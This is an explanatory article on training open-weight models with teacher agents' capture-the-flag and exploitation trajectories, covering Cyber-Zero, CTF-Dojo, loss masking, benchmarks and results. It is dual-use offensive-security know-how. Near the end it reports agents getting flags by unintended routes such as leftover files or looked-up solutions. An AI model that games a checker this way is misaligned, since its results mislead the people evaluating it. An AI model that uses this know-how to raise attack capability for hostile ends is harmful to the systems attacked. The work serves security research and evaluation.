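# Training open models on frontier agent trajectories for offensive security tasks

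## What does it mean to train an open model on another agent's hacking runs?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that encode its knowledge and behavior. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their main models but keep the weights private, so these models are called closed. Anyone can download, run and further train an open-weight model. Examples include the Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM families from China, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

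Researchers have tried to make open-weight models better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems by training them to reproduce full records of a stronger model working through security exercises. The stronger model is called the teacher, and the open-weight model is called the student. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation, and the passing of an ability from teacher to student is called transfer. If the student can also use the ability on tasks unlike those in its training, it has generalised.

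Defenders want such models because they can run them privately and adapt them to their own code. Attackers may want them for the same reasons. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing only the released version of an open-weight model misses part of the risk, because a determined attacker can train it further and the developer can do little to intervene after release.

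Open-weight models were initially poor at offensive security tasks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with real, publicly known vulnerabilities in which GPT-4 exploited most of them and the eight open models exploited none. The gap has since narrowed, and some newer open models are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

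### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own only writes text. It becomes an agent when software runs the commands it writes and feeds the results back to it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) describes this as a loop with three steps. First, the model reads its memory and writes a response containing an action, usually a command for a Linux terminal. The software then executes the action, which may change the state of the machine, and returns an observation, such as the contents of a file or an error message. Finally, the software adds the response and the observation to the memory. The run ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

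The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, sets the format for the model's commands, and determines how much of the run's history stays in memory. The Cybench agent, for example, kept the task description and its last three exchanges with the machine. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced EnIGMA+, a scaffold for security exercises that ends a run after 40 turns and shortens very long outputs from some analysis tools.

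The choice of scaffold affects scores. When Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a fuller terminal and web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better and GPT-4o did worse. Two models are therefore hard to compare unless both ran in the same scaffold. A student trained on runs from one scaffold also learns that scaffold's format, so part of its gain may come from making fewer formatting errors rather than from improved security skill.

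### Capture-the-flag challenges and penetration tests

Most of the exercises are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are security puzzles where the solver must recover a hidden string called the flag. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) traces CTF competitions back to the DEFCON hacker conference in 1993. In the common "Jeopardy" format, each puzzle stands alone and belongs to a category. Cryptography puzzles involve breaking a cipher, forensics puzzles involve recovering data from damaged or disguised files, and reverse-engineering puzzles involve working out what a compiled program does. Binary exploitation and web puzzles involve exploiting a flaw in a running program or website, and a miscellaneous category holds the rest.

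CTF challenges are attractive for machine learning because a computer can check whether the agent has found the flag. Shao and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this makes the challenges useful for training as well as testing, since a model can attempt them repeatedly, with success as the training signal.

Penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses, is closer to professional practice than CTF puzzles are. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists its usual phases: reconnaissance, scanning for vulnerabilities, exploitation, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines on the network, and reporting. An agent has to use what it found in one phase during the next. CTF puzzles test this only in part. They often contain planted clues, and many involve one prepared machine with one service. The survey,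 which reviewed 81 papers, concludes that CTF-style tests tend to overstate what agents could do against real systems.

### A run, turn by turn

A trajectory is the record of one agent run. It contains the task, the agent's reasoning, its commands, the tools' outputs and the result. The invented example below is a very simple beginners' puzzle. According to the task description, a file named note.txt hides a flag. The agent needs four turns to solve the puzzle.

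| Turn | Agent's reasoning and command (the student learns to predict this) | Tool output (the student only reads this) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task mentions a note, so read it first. `cat note.txt` | `ZmxhZ3t0ZWFfYXRfZm91cn0=` |
| 2 | This could be text with every letter shifted thirteen places. `tr 'A-Za-z' 'N-ZA-Mn-za-m' < note.txt` | `MzkuM3g0MJSsLKEsMz91pa0=` |
| 3 | Still meaningless. The equals sign at the end is typical of base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. `base64 -d note.txt` | `flag{tea_at_four}` |
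| 4 | That has the form of a flag. Submit it. | Correct |

The puzzle requires hardly any rare knowledge, but the record shows a way of working in which the agent looks first, tries a simple idea, notices that it failed, and uses a detail of the earlier output to choose the next idea. Real trajectories have the same structure but may run to dozens of turns, with outputs that fill many pages.

### The training loss

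The basic method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model that has already had its general training learns to predict each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a set of examples. Before training, the researcher marks each token in the trajectory by its source. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, gives the usual convention, which is to mark a token 1 if a model wrote it and 0 if the environment inserted it. Only tokens marked 1 count towards the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and the others are called "masked".

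Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, write the loss in a form that, for the standard case, comes down to

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

Here $y_i$ is the token at position $i$ in the trajectory, and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. $A$ is the set of positions the teacher wrote, meaning its reasoning and commands, and $|A|$ is the size of that set. $\theta$ is the student's weights, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's token given $y_{<i}$. The logarithm turns a low probability into a large penalty. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The loss is the average penalty over $A$, and training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to reduce it.

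Tool outputs are missing from $A$ but present in $y_{<i}$, so the student learns what to do given what has just happened. In the example, it is never trained to produce the encoded string. At turn 3, its context contains that string and the failed letter shift, and training raises the probability that it will try base64 next.

The formula also needs only the teacher's text, so copying trajectories works with any teacher whose runs a researcher can record. Some other forms of distillation compare the two models' full probability distributions at each token, which requires access to the teacher's internals.

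The usual argument for masking is that a deployed agent never has to write tool outputs, so learning to predict them is wasted effort or even harmful. *AgentTune* (2026) tested this with small student models on legal questions, where the tool outputs were retrieved passages. On one of its two tests, masking raised the share of correct answers to 45.8%, 4.8 points above training on the whole record. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues found more complicated results for terminal work, and understanding them requires two more concepts, reinforcement learning and pass@k.

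### Keeping only the runs that worked

A teacher often fails, and a student trained on failed runs may copy the mistakes. The standard remedy is rejection sampling, which means collecting many runs, checking each one, and training only on those that pass. In a CTF challenge, a run passes if it finds the correct flag, so the example run above would go into the training set because its last row contains the word "Correct".

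*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this filter matters when training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model, on software repair tasks. The model solved 28.5% of the test tasks after training on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs, and 30.9% after training on the successful runs alone. It solved 32.2% when training included the failed runs but masked out of the loss the steps that another model judged harmful.

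The filter helps, but less than one might expect. The same student scored 7.0% before any of this training, according to an earlier paper that used the same scaffold. Students trained on failed runs alone averaged 28.5% over three training runs. Most of the gain came from training on a competent agent's work, whether or not the agent succeeded. Failed runs consist mostly of sensible steps, and the judging model marked only about 7% of their steps as harmful. These software results don't show whether the same holds for hacking, where a run can go wrong for much longer before there is any sign of it.

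Rejection sampling also keeps or discards each run as a whole, so the mistaken letter shift at turn 2 of the example would stay in the training set along with the good steps. That may be useful, since the student also trains on the teacher's recovery.

### Reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, the student practises only on situations the teacher encountered. When it acts on its own, it will make different mistakes and reach situations that none of the teacher's records cover. Reinforcement learning addresses this by letting the student make its own attempts, without being shown the right commands. A checker rewards success, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely.

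Learning from rewards frees the student from the teacher's habits. He and colleagues describe the field shifting from imitating demonstrations to learning from rewards, and credit the newer method with previously undocumented attack strategies. But a student that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from, so researchers often train it to imitate the teacher first, so that it succeeds some of the time, and then train it with rewards.

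### Counting successes

An agent's choices are partly random, so the same model may solve a puzzle on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. Researchers usually make a larger number of attempts, $n$, count the successes, $c$, and estimate the figure for each task as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

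The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ all fail. With 4 successes in 16 attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 73%. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves a task, while pass@16 is closer to measuring whether it can solve the task at all, which may matter more if an attacker can retry freely.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues ran an experiment that shows why the two can differ. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 50,000 terminal trajectories from a DeepSeek teacher and then applied reinforcement learning. They did this once with tool outputs masked from the loss and once with them included. The scores are percentages on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

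| Training of Qwen3-8B | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Copying, outputs masked | 9.2 | 24.7 |
| Copying, outputs included | 7.9 | 22.5 |
| Outputs masked, then reinforcement learning | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| Outputs included, then reinforcement learning | 11.0 | 27.0 |

In the standard version, copying more than tripled the model's reliability and more than doubled the range of tasks it could solve. Reinforcement learning then improved its reliability but did not widen that range. The student that had also learned to predict tool outputs was slightly worse after copying, but reinforcement learning did widen its range. One explanation is that predicting an output forces the model to represent what a command will do, which leaves it with more than one plausible next move. *AgentTune* found the opposite, perhaps because a retrieved legal passage is not the consequence of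 an action in the same sense. The differences are a few points on 89 tasks, and the benchmark covers general terminal work rather than hacking specifically, so masking tool outputs remains the default, though it may not be the better choice.

Scores also need a point of comparison. A convenient measure is the gap closed, which is the student's gain from training divided by the difference between its untrained score and a frontier model's score. The result depends on the frontier model chosen and the date of the comparison. If training lifts a student from 20% to 35% and the best closed model scores 50%, the student has closed half the gap. If next year's closed model scores 80%, the same student has closed only a quarter.

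### The tests

Six benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, recur in this research. Three consist of CTF challenges.

*InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from picoCTF, each with an instruction, some files and a hidden flag. It is the easiest of the six sets, because picoCTF is a practice platform that *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) places at high-school level.

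NYU CTF Bench has 200 university-level challenges from New York University's annual student competition. They cover all six of the usual categories.

Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest task and almost 25 hours for the hardest.

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) is a penetration-testing benchmark with 22 basic exercises of the kind found in security courses and 11 built on real vulnerabilities published between 2014 and 2024. An agent must find the vulnerable machine on a small network, break in and read a flag. Intermediate milestones show how far a failed attempt got.

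The last two use vulnerabilities in real software, and the goal is usually a proof of concept, an input that triggers a vulnerability to show that it exists. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects and gives the agent the code and a description of the flaw. The agent's input must crash the version from before the repair but not the repaired version, which rules out crashes unrelated to that flaw.

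*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 verified vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. One task is to produce a proof of concept, and the other, which is defensive, is to write a patch.

Scores on small test sets are coarse. Each Cybench task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so a five-point gain means solving two more tasks. Zhuo and colleagues also used slightly reduced sets of 91 InterCode-CTF tasks and 192 NYU tasks, because they could not get the remaining 17 to run.

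### Who the teachers are

Published work seldom uses the strongest closed model as the teacher, though it would be the obvious choice, because closed providers restrict the use of their models' outputs for training other models. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) gives these restrictions as its reason for avoiding models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It used two open-weight teachers, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder. Cyber-Zero, an earlier project by the same team, used only DeepSeek-V3-0324. The restrictions don't limit what a provider does with its own models, so OpenAI was free to train gpt-oss further on CTF challenges.

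"Frontier" trajectories are therefore often trajectories from the best open-weight model of the time, so a student can match its teacher and still trail stronger models. In the CTF-Dojo tests, for example, the teacher DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 30.3% of the challenges, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 39.0%.

One published exception is *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), which used OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4-mini alongside the open-weight Gemma 4 31B. GPT-5.4-mini is not OpenAI's strongest model either, but it repaired 74.0% of the 150 SEC-bench vulnerabilities in the paper's test. When SEC-bench appeared in 2025, the best agents scored 34.0% on the full set.

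Copying from closed models may also happen outside published research. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these. The laboratories mainly targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding.

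This is an allegation, and Lichtenberg (2026) reported it as one in *Fortune*. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method, and laboratories routinely apply it to their own models. But if the allegation is right, some open-weight models may already have habits learned from a closed one, and a researcher who picks an open-weight teacher to stay within the rules could be passing those habits on. Anthropic's statement does not mention DeepSeek-V3-0324 or Qwen3-Coder, so this is only a possibility for the experiments that used them as teachers.

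## Can a model learn from simulated hacking runs?

By 2024 researchers had CTF benchmarks and scaffolds for running models on them, but open-weight models did badly. Shao and colleagues gave five models five attempts at each NYU puzzle and counted it as solved if any attempt found the flag. GPT-4 did best overall but solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles in each category. The two open-weight models, Mixtral and Llama 3, solved none. Problems with the scaffold may partly explain this, since neither model had built-in support for calling tools.

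The gap was smaller on Cybench. Zhang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven of the 40 tasks, while the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral 8x22B solved three each, as did Google's closed Gemini 1.5 Pro. Without step-by-step guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

The obvious remedy was to train open models on similar puzzles, but InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench contained only test tasks, and training on those would have made the scores meaningless. Working versions of other puzzles were hard to find because many need a server to attack, and competition organisers seldom keep the servers running for long.

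The writeups that contestants publish to explain how they solved a puzzle do survive, but they lack the full sequence of commands and outputs that a student model would train on. In Cyber-Zero, released in August 2025 and presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Zhuo and colleagues used a language model to simulate the missing sequence, without running a real machine.

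### Turning a writeup into a run

The team collected writeups from CTFtime, a website where contestants post them. They discarded very short ones and used DeepSeek-V3-0324 to fill in missing puzzle descriptions and file lists and to extract each flag. They excluded every competition that supplied puzzles for the three test benchmarks. This left 6,188 writeups covering 4,610 puzzles from 543 competitions.

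DeepSeek-V3-0324 then filled two roles. As the contestant, it received the task description and file list, reasoned about what to do, and issued one command per turn. As the terminal, it received each command and simulated a Linux machine's output. Only the terminal model had access to the writeup and the flag.

A writeup of the earlier note.txt puzzle might mention only that the note contained base64 text. The terminal model would then have to invent the encoded string when the contestant opened the file and a plausible wrong result when the contestant tried the letter shift. After the base64 command, it would have to print the flag. The terminal model only has to make these replies look right, whereas a real machine would compute them.

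The contestant model struggled to find flags unaided, so the terminal model could add a short hint, such as a suggestion to look at a file again, when the contestant repeated a mistake or went in an unproductive direction. Zhuo and colleagues describe these hints as crucial for collecting enough successful runs. They told the contestant model to present hints as its own ideas and to make some mistakes on purpose, so that the records would include recovery from errors.

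To stay in the training set, a run had to end with the correct flag, follow the scaffold's format, and contain terminal output in the expected form. Another language model then checked that the run agreed with the writeup. Three runs per writeup gave 18,564 runs in total, and 9,464 remained after these filters and a length limit.

The flag check is weaker evidence here than in a real exercise, because the terminal model had the flag from the start and determined which commands would reveal it. A correct flag shows only that a language model given the solution accepted the commands.

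### How much the students improved

The team trained several open-weight models on the 9,464 runs by supervised fine-tuning, then tested them on real puzzles with a real terminal. The scores below are the percentages of tasks each model solved with one attempt per task. The number in each Qwen name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | InterCode-CTF (91 tasks) | NYU CTF Bench (192) | Cybench (40) | All 323 tasks |
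|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 41.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.8 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 60.4 | 2.6 | 12.5 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 73.6 | 9.9 | 20.0 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 65.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 82.4 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (teacher) | 82.5 | 6.2 | 27.5 | 30.3 |

The largest student went from 71 solved tasks to 108. This is a gain of 11.4 percentage points, the figure in the paper's conclusion, if the untrained model scored 22.0%, as one table reports. The abstract instead reports a gain of 13.1 points, which is consistent with another table that puts the untrained model's score at 20.3%.

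This student also outscored its teacher overall, though the teacher has about twenty times as many weights. The lead comes entirely from NYU CTF Bench, where the student solved 26 tasks and the teacher 12. They tied on InterCode-CTF, and on Cybench the teacher solved 11 tasks to the student's seven. NYU tasks make up well over half of the total, so they dominate the overall score.

A student can beat its teacher in this way because it was trained on runs that were better than the teacher's ordinary work. DeepSeek had hints drawn from human solutions during the simulation, and the filters kept only its successes. The student was also trained on thousands of examples in the scaffold's format, while DeepSeek was tested without such training. Qwen3's general training data may also have included solutions to some of the older NYU puzzles, and learning to act as an agent could have helped it use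 them. Leaving those competitions out of Cyber-Zero would not prevent that.

The abstract generously describes the best student as matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved more of the tasks (37.2%). But the student was much cheaper to run. At the lowest listed prices, its successful runs cost $0.59, compared with $22.16 for Claude's.

Part of the improvement came from agents getting stuck less often. Zhuo and colleagues counted the runs in which an agent issued the same command three times in a row. On NYU CTF Bench, training cut the share of such runs from 44.0% to 21.1% for Qwen3-8B, and from 22.9% to 15.4% for Qwen3-32B. Repeating itself less leaves an agent more turns to try other ideas, even if it has learned nothing new about security.

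The benefit also depended on the model being trained. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from an older Qwen family, started at 23.2%, slightly ahead of Qwen3-32B, but reached only 27.9%. Qwen3-32B improved more than twice as much after training on the same records.

### More puzzles, more runs and more attempts

The team varied the training data in two ways. First, they trained students on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the puzzles. Scores mostly rose with the number of puzzles, but training on a small share could lower them slightly. Qwen3-14B solved 60.4% of InterCode-CTF before any training, 58.2% after training on 10% of the puzzles, and 73.6% after training on all of them. The drop amounts to two tasks out of 91, so it may be chance, but the result suggests that a few hundred puzzles' worth of simulated runs were not enough to help this model on easy tasks.

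They then kept the puzzles fixed and varied the number of runs for each. Qwen3-14B solved 11 tasks (5.7%) on NYU CTF Bench when trained on one run per writeup, and 19 (9.9%) when trained on three. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of approaches and recoveries in the extra runs. That is plausible, but three runs per writeup also means about three times as much training text. The earlier experiment, which varied the puzzles, has the same weakness. To separate variety from quantity, they needed to hold the total number of runs constant.

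Another test gave the finished models up to five attempts per task. On NYU CTF Bench, the trained Qwen3-14B scored 7.7% at pass@1 and 9.6% at pass@2, while the untrained version scored 2.0% and 3.0%. The trained model stayed ahead through all five attempts. If training had only made it more reliable on puzzles it could already solve, the untrained model should have started to catch up with more attempts, though five may be too few to show this.

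The same test gives an idea of how precise the main results are. Qwen3-14B scored 9.9% on NYU CTF Bench when it always chose the most likely next token and 7.7% when it chose partly at random, a difference of about four tasks with no change to the model.

### Starting from a software-engineering agent

If trajectories mainly teach a model how to work through a terminal, training on another kind of terminal work should help with hacking. The team could examine this with SWE-agent-LM, a family of open-weight models built on Qwen2.5-Coder, the programming version of Qwen2.5, and trained to act as software-engineering agents. The team tested these models before and after training on the Cyber-Zero runs. The scores are percentages of all 323 tasks.

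| Starting model | Before security training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10.8 | 16.8 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 23.2 | 27.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 12.7 | 26.3 |

Before security training, the software agents did much worse than ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the skills used in debugging and writing code do not transfer to security, which needs more exploration and different tools.

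The software agents nearly caught up after training, which suggests that they weren't missing an ability that security work requires. A lack of security knowledge probably doesn't explain the 7B model's zero either, because many InterCode-CTF puzzles are easy. When the team read its runs, they found basic failures to follow instructions. Narrow training had probably made the model rigid, and practice in the new setting repaired most of the damage. But the software training gave no lasting advantage, so the experiment offers no evidence that skill at repairing software makes security skill easier to learn.

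The comparison at 32B is in some doubt because it is unclear which Qwen model was the baseline. In their later paper on CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues list the same baseline scores under the name Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. If that name is right, the 10.5-point deficit is the direct effect of the software training, but if the baseline was the general-purpose version, some of the deficit could reflect differences between the two Qwen models.

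### What an invented terminal can teach wrongly

One of the runs that Zhuo and colleagues print in full shows how the simulation can go wrong. In a cryptography puzzle, the terminal model lists a file called output.txt with a size of 785 bytes. When the contestant opens the file, the terminal model prints more than a thousand digits, which could not fit in 785 bytes, along with lines of program code that do not belong in an output file. The contestant does not detect either error and goes on to find the flag, so the run passed the filters.

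If the loss masks tool outputs, the student does not learn to write them, but it still learns to carry on when a file's size and contents disagree. On a real machine, that mismatch might be a clue or a sign that something has failed.

Binary exploitation is probably more exposed to this problem. An attack on a running program can depend on exact positions in memory, and a real machine will crash if the attacker's input is slightly off. The terminal model cannot run the program and can only compare the attempt with the writeup, so it may simulate success for an input that would have failed. The student then learns to stop at attacks that are only nearly right.

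The hints could also teach a student model to wait for help that a real terminal never gives, instead of recognizing on its own that an approach has failed. The fall in repeated commands suggests that this did little harm.

Training on badly simulated runs can make a model worse. In a separate experiment, the team had a model write each run in a single pass, playing both parts. These runs were shorter and more direct, with few errors. After training on them, Qwen3-8B solved 25.3% of InterCode-CTF, down from 41.8% before training, and nothing on the other two benchmarks. The share of InterCode-CTF runs with repeated commands rose from 36.0% to 73.5%, whereas training on the two-part simulation lowered it to 11.1%. Apparently the student model's training runs need to include errors and recoveries, even invented ones, because otherwise it has no example to follow when a real command fails.

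How serious the remaining errors are depends partly on how well a language model can imitate a terminal. Ragsdale and Boppana (2026) point out in *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models* that real output depends on a machine's files, permissions, variables and installed programs. They trained five small models on a million recorded examples from one environment. In one version of the task, they supplied the fixed wording of each reply and the model filled in the rest. On a scale where 1 means identical to the real output, the replies averaged 0.964 when little was missing and 0.772 when the missing parts were longest. DeepSeek-V3-0324 is about a thousand times larger than the biggest of these models, so the figures do not apply to it directly, but it also lacks information about the contents of an unfamiliar machine.

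Cyber-Zero's task is easier because its simulated terminal doesn't have to match a particular machine, only be self-consistent and behave like Linux. *From Word to World* (2025) gives some reason to think that models can learn this. It reports that fine-tuned models simulated well-structured text environments consistently over long runs. However, DeepSeek-V3-0324, which simulated the terminal for Cyber-Zero, was given only instructions and no such fine-tuning.

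Simulated practice has also worked outside security. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) reports that models trained on simulated data scored above GPT-4 on average across its agent benchmarks. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) reports that agents can learn tool use better from environments simulated by a free model with 8 billion parameters than from realistic data.

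The most ambitious example is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), which trained simulators of terminals and six other environments on more than 10 million records of real interactions. Agents that practised in the simulations improved more than agents that practised only in real environments. One reason is that researchers can control a simulator, for instance by making it leave out part of an answer so that the agent has to take extra steps to get it.

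These successes show that an agent can learn from a simulated environment. They are weaker evidence about Cyber-Zero, because Qwen's simulators had learned from real output and its agents were doing general tool use and web search. Hacking also tends to push a system into states its designers did not plan for. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such simulators, warns that simulated replies drift from real ones when an agent reaches states the simulator was not built for.

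If simulated terminals seriously harmed training, the students should have gained least on the harder benchmarks, where details probably matter most. Zhuo and colleagues noticed that adding training puzzles helped less on Cybench than on InterCode-CTF, and suggested that unverified runs may not capture the reasoning that professional puzzles need. The main results partly fit this explanation. The untrained Qwen3-32B failed 31 InterCode-CTF tasks, and training cut that number by about half. Training cut failures by only 13% on Cybench and 9% on NYU CTF Bench.

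But harder puzzles would yield smaller gains even if every training run were perfect. The comparison with the teacher is also inconsistent. The student solved fewer tasks than its teacher on Cybench, as one would expect if simulated terminals had taught it badly, but more than twice as many on the university-level NYU puzzles. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so a few lucky or unlucky runs could account for much of the deficit. Comparing results by puzzle category would be a better test, because cryptography often depends on mathematics that is the same on any machine, while binary exploitation depends on how a particular program behaves. The most direct test would be to train the same students on runs from real machines, as the team later did with CTF-Dojo.

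## What changes when the runs are executed and checked?

In the same month as Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues released CTF-Dojo, a collection of 658 CTF puzzles that an agent can attack. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Each puzzle runs in a container, an isolated environment that behaves like a small Linux computer. The container executes the agent's commands, so every output in the record comes from a real machine.

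### Building the practice machines

The puzzles come from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025. Their files are in an archive run by pwn.college, a security teaching platform at Arizona State University. Setting up a puzzle by hand can take an expert an hour, because they have to work out which software, libraries and network ports it needs. The team had DeepSeek-V3-0324 write the configuration files instead, which cut the average time to half a second.

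The team repeated the process three times for every puzzle, and 650 of the 658 passed the automatic checks each time, meaning that the container started without errors and any service inside it answered on the expected port. The team also tried a tenth of the puzzles by hand. These checks show that a puzzle runs but don't establish that it can be solved.

The two teachers, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, then each attempted every puzzle six times, with the same scaffold and 40-turn limit as before. Together they solved 274 puzzles in 1,006 successful runs. The team removed duplicates and kept at most two runs per puzzle, so that easy puzzles would not dominate the training set. This left 486 runs.

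The teachers solved 141 of the 228 cryptography puzzles but only 20 of the 163 binary exploitation puzzles. The training set therefore has rather few examples of binary exploitation, where an invented terminal seems most likely to mislead a student and real execution should help most.

### Almost the same score from a twentieth of the runs

The team trained three Qwen3 models on the 486 runs, with the same settings they had used for Cyber-Zero. The scores are percentages of all 323 test tasks.

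| Student | Untrained | Trained on 486 executed runs | Trained on 9,464 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 18.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1 | 25.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0 | 31.9 | 33.4 |

The largest student went from 71 solved tasks to 103, while its Cyber-Zero counterpart reached 108. Training on the executed runs therefore gave 86% of Cyber-Zero's improvement with about a twentieth of the data. The share was lower for the smaller students, at 62% for the 14B model and 56% for the 8B. Perhaps a larger model already has more of the necessary skill and needs fewer examples to start using it.

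The latest version of the paper reports a best gain of 9.9 points. Earlier versions and the conference abstract by Zhuo and colleagues report 11.6. The trained student's score is 31.9% in all of them, so the untrained model's score must differ. The same apparently explains the conflicting gains in the Cyber-Zero paper.

Simulated terminals don't seem to have seriously harmed the Cyber-Zero students, since training on executed runs gave no advantage on the harder tests. The two 32B students solved seven Cybench tasks each, and on NYU CTF Bench the student trained on executed runs solved 20 tasks, compared with 26 for the Cyber-Zero student. The student trained on executed runs was ahead only on the easy InterCode-CTF puzzles, by one task.

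The executed data looks better per run. Training Qwen3-14B on a tenth of the Cyber-Zero puzzles, or roughly 950 runs, slightly lowered its InterCode-CTF score, whereas training on the 486 executed runs raised it from 60.4% to 71.4%. Training on only 100 executed runs left Qwen3-14B at 19.8% overall, just below its untrained score. But scores generally rose almost linearly with the number of executed runs, so training on more than 486 would probably have raised them further.

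### Hints, varied machines and a second teacher

Weaker models solved few of the puzzles unaided, so the team gave them hints. They found writeups for 150 of the puzzles, deleted any flags, and added one writeup to the task description as inspiration. Across six models, this raised the average number of solved puzzles from 168 to 217. Qwen3-14B, the weakest, rose from about 85 to 139, while DeepSeek-V3-0324 rose only from about 200 to 223. Part of the gain presumably came from knowing the right method.

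The team removed the writeups from the records before training, and read a fifth of the records to make sure that the teacher's reasoning did not repeat them. But the writeups could still have influenced what the teacher did. A teacher that has read a solution may choose the right attack immediately, and the student then practises making the same choice without seeing any reason for it. The experiment counted solved puzzles and did not compare students trained with and without runs that used writeups, so it does not show whether training on those runs works as well as training on unaided ones.

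The team also varied the machines between attempts. They changed port numbers, file locations and installed packages, added irrelevant code, and generated new flags where the puzzle allowed it. After four attempts per puzzle, Qwen3-Coder had solved 211 puzzles on varied machines and 169 on fixed ones. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had solved 217 and 156, respectively.

Zhuo and colleagues say that varying the configuration helped the teachers solve more puzzles because some of the automatically built machines had faulty settings, and a new configuration gave the agent another chance of getting one that worked. If so, some of the puzzles that passed the checks were impossible to solve as first built. The paper's other explanation, that variety prevents overfitting (learning accidental details of the practice machine instead of the skill), is less convincing. Preventing overfitting could well help a student,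 but it can't explain why the teachers solved more puzzles, because they were not learning anything between attempts.

An appendix compares training on both teachers' runs with training on only one teacher's. Both teachers solved the same 181 puzzles, Qwen3-Coder alone solved another 44, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 alone solved another 49. The 32B student scored 31.9% when trained on both sets of runs, 31.3% on the DeepSeek runs alone, and 29.4% on the Qwen runs alone. The combination was also best for the two smaller students. However, adding Qwen's runs to DeepSeek's gained only two to four tasks out of 323, and some of the benefit may come from the combined set having more examples.

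### What a captured flag verifies

Cyber-Zero used a language model to simulate the environment, and that model was given the flag and controlled when to reveal it. When an attack runs in a real container, even a small mistake makes it fail, and the record includes the real error message. A correct flag is therefore much better evidence that the attack worked than it is in a simulation.

The check only compares two strings, so it doesn't show how the agent obtained the flag. The agent may have carried out the intended attack, found the flag in a file that the organisers forgot to remove, remembered a published solution, or looked one up online. Generating a new flag for each attempt prevents the agent from using a remembered or looked-up flag, but some puzzles in the archive have one fixed flag. The check can also reject a correct solution if the flag was recorded wrongly, and the team found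 four errors in the original archive.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this matters. The study ran six strong models, among them Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 240 puzzles from four test sets, including InterCode-CTF and Cybench. The 1,435 attempts produced 1,056 correct flags.

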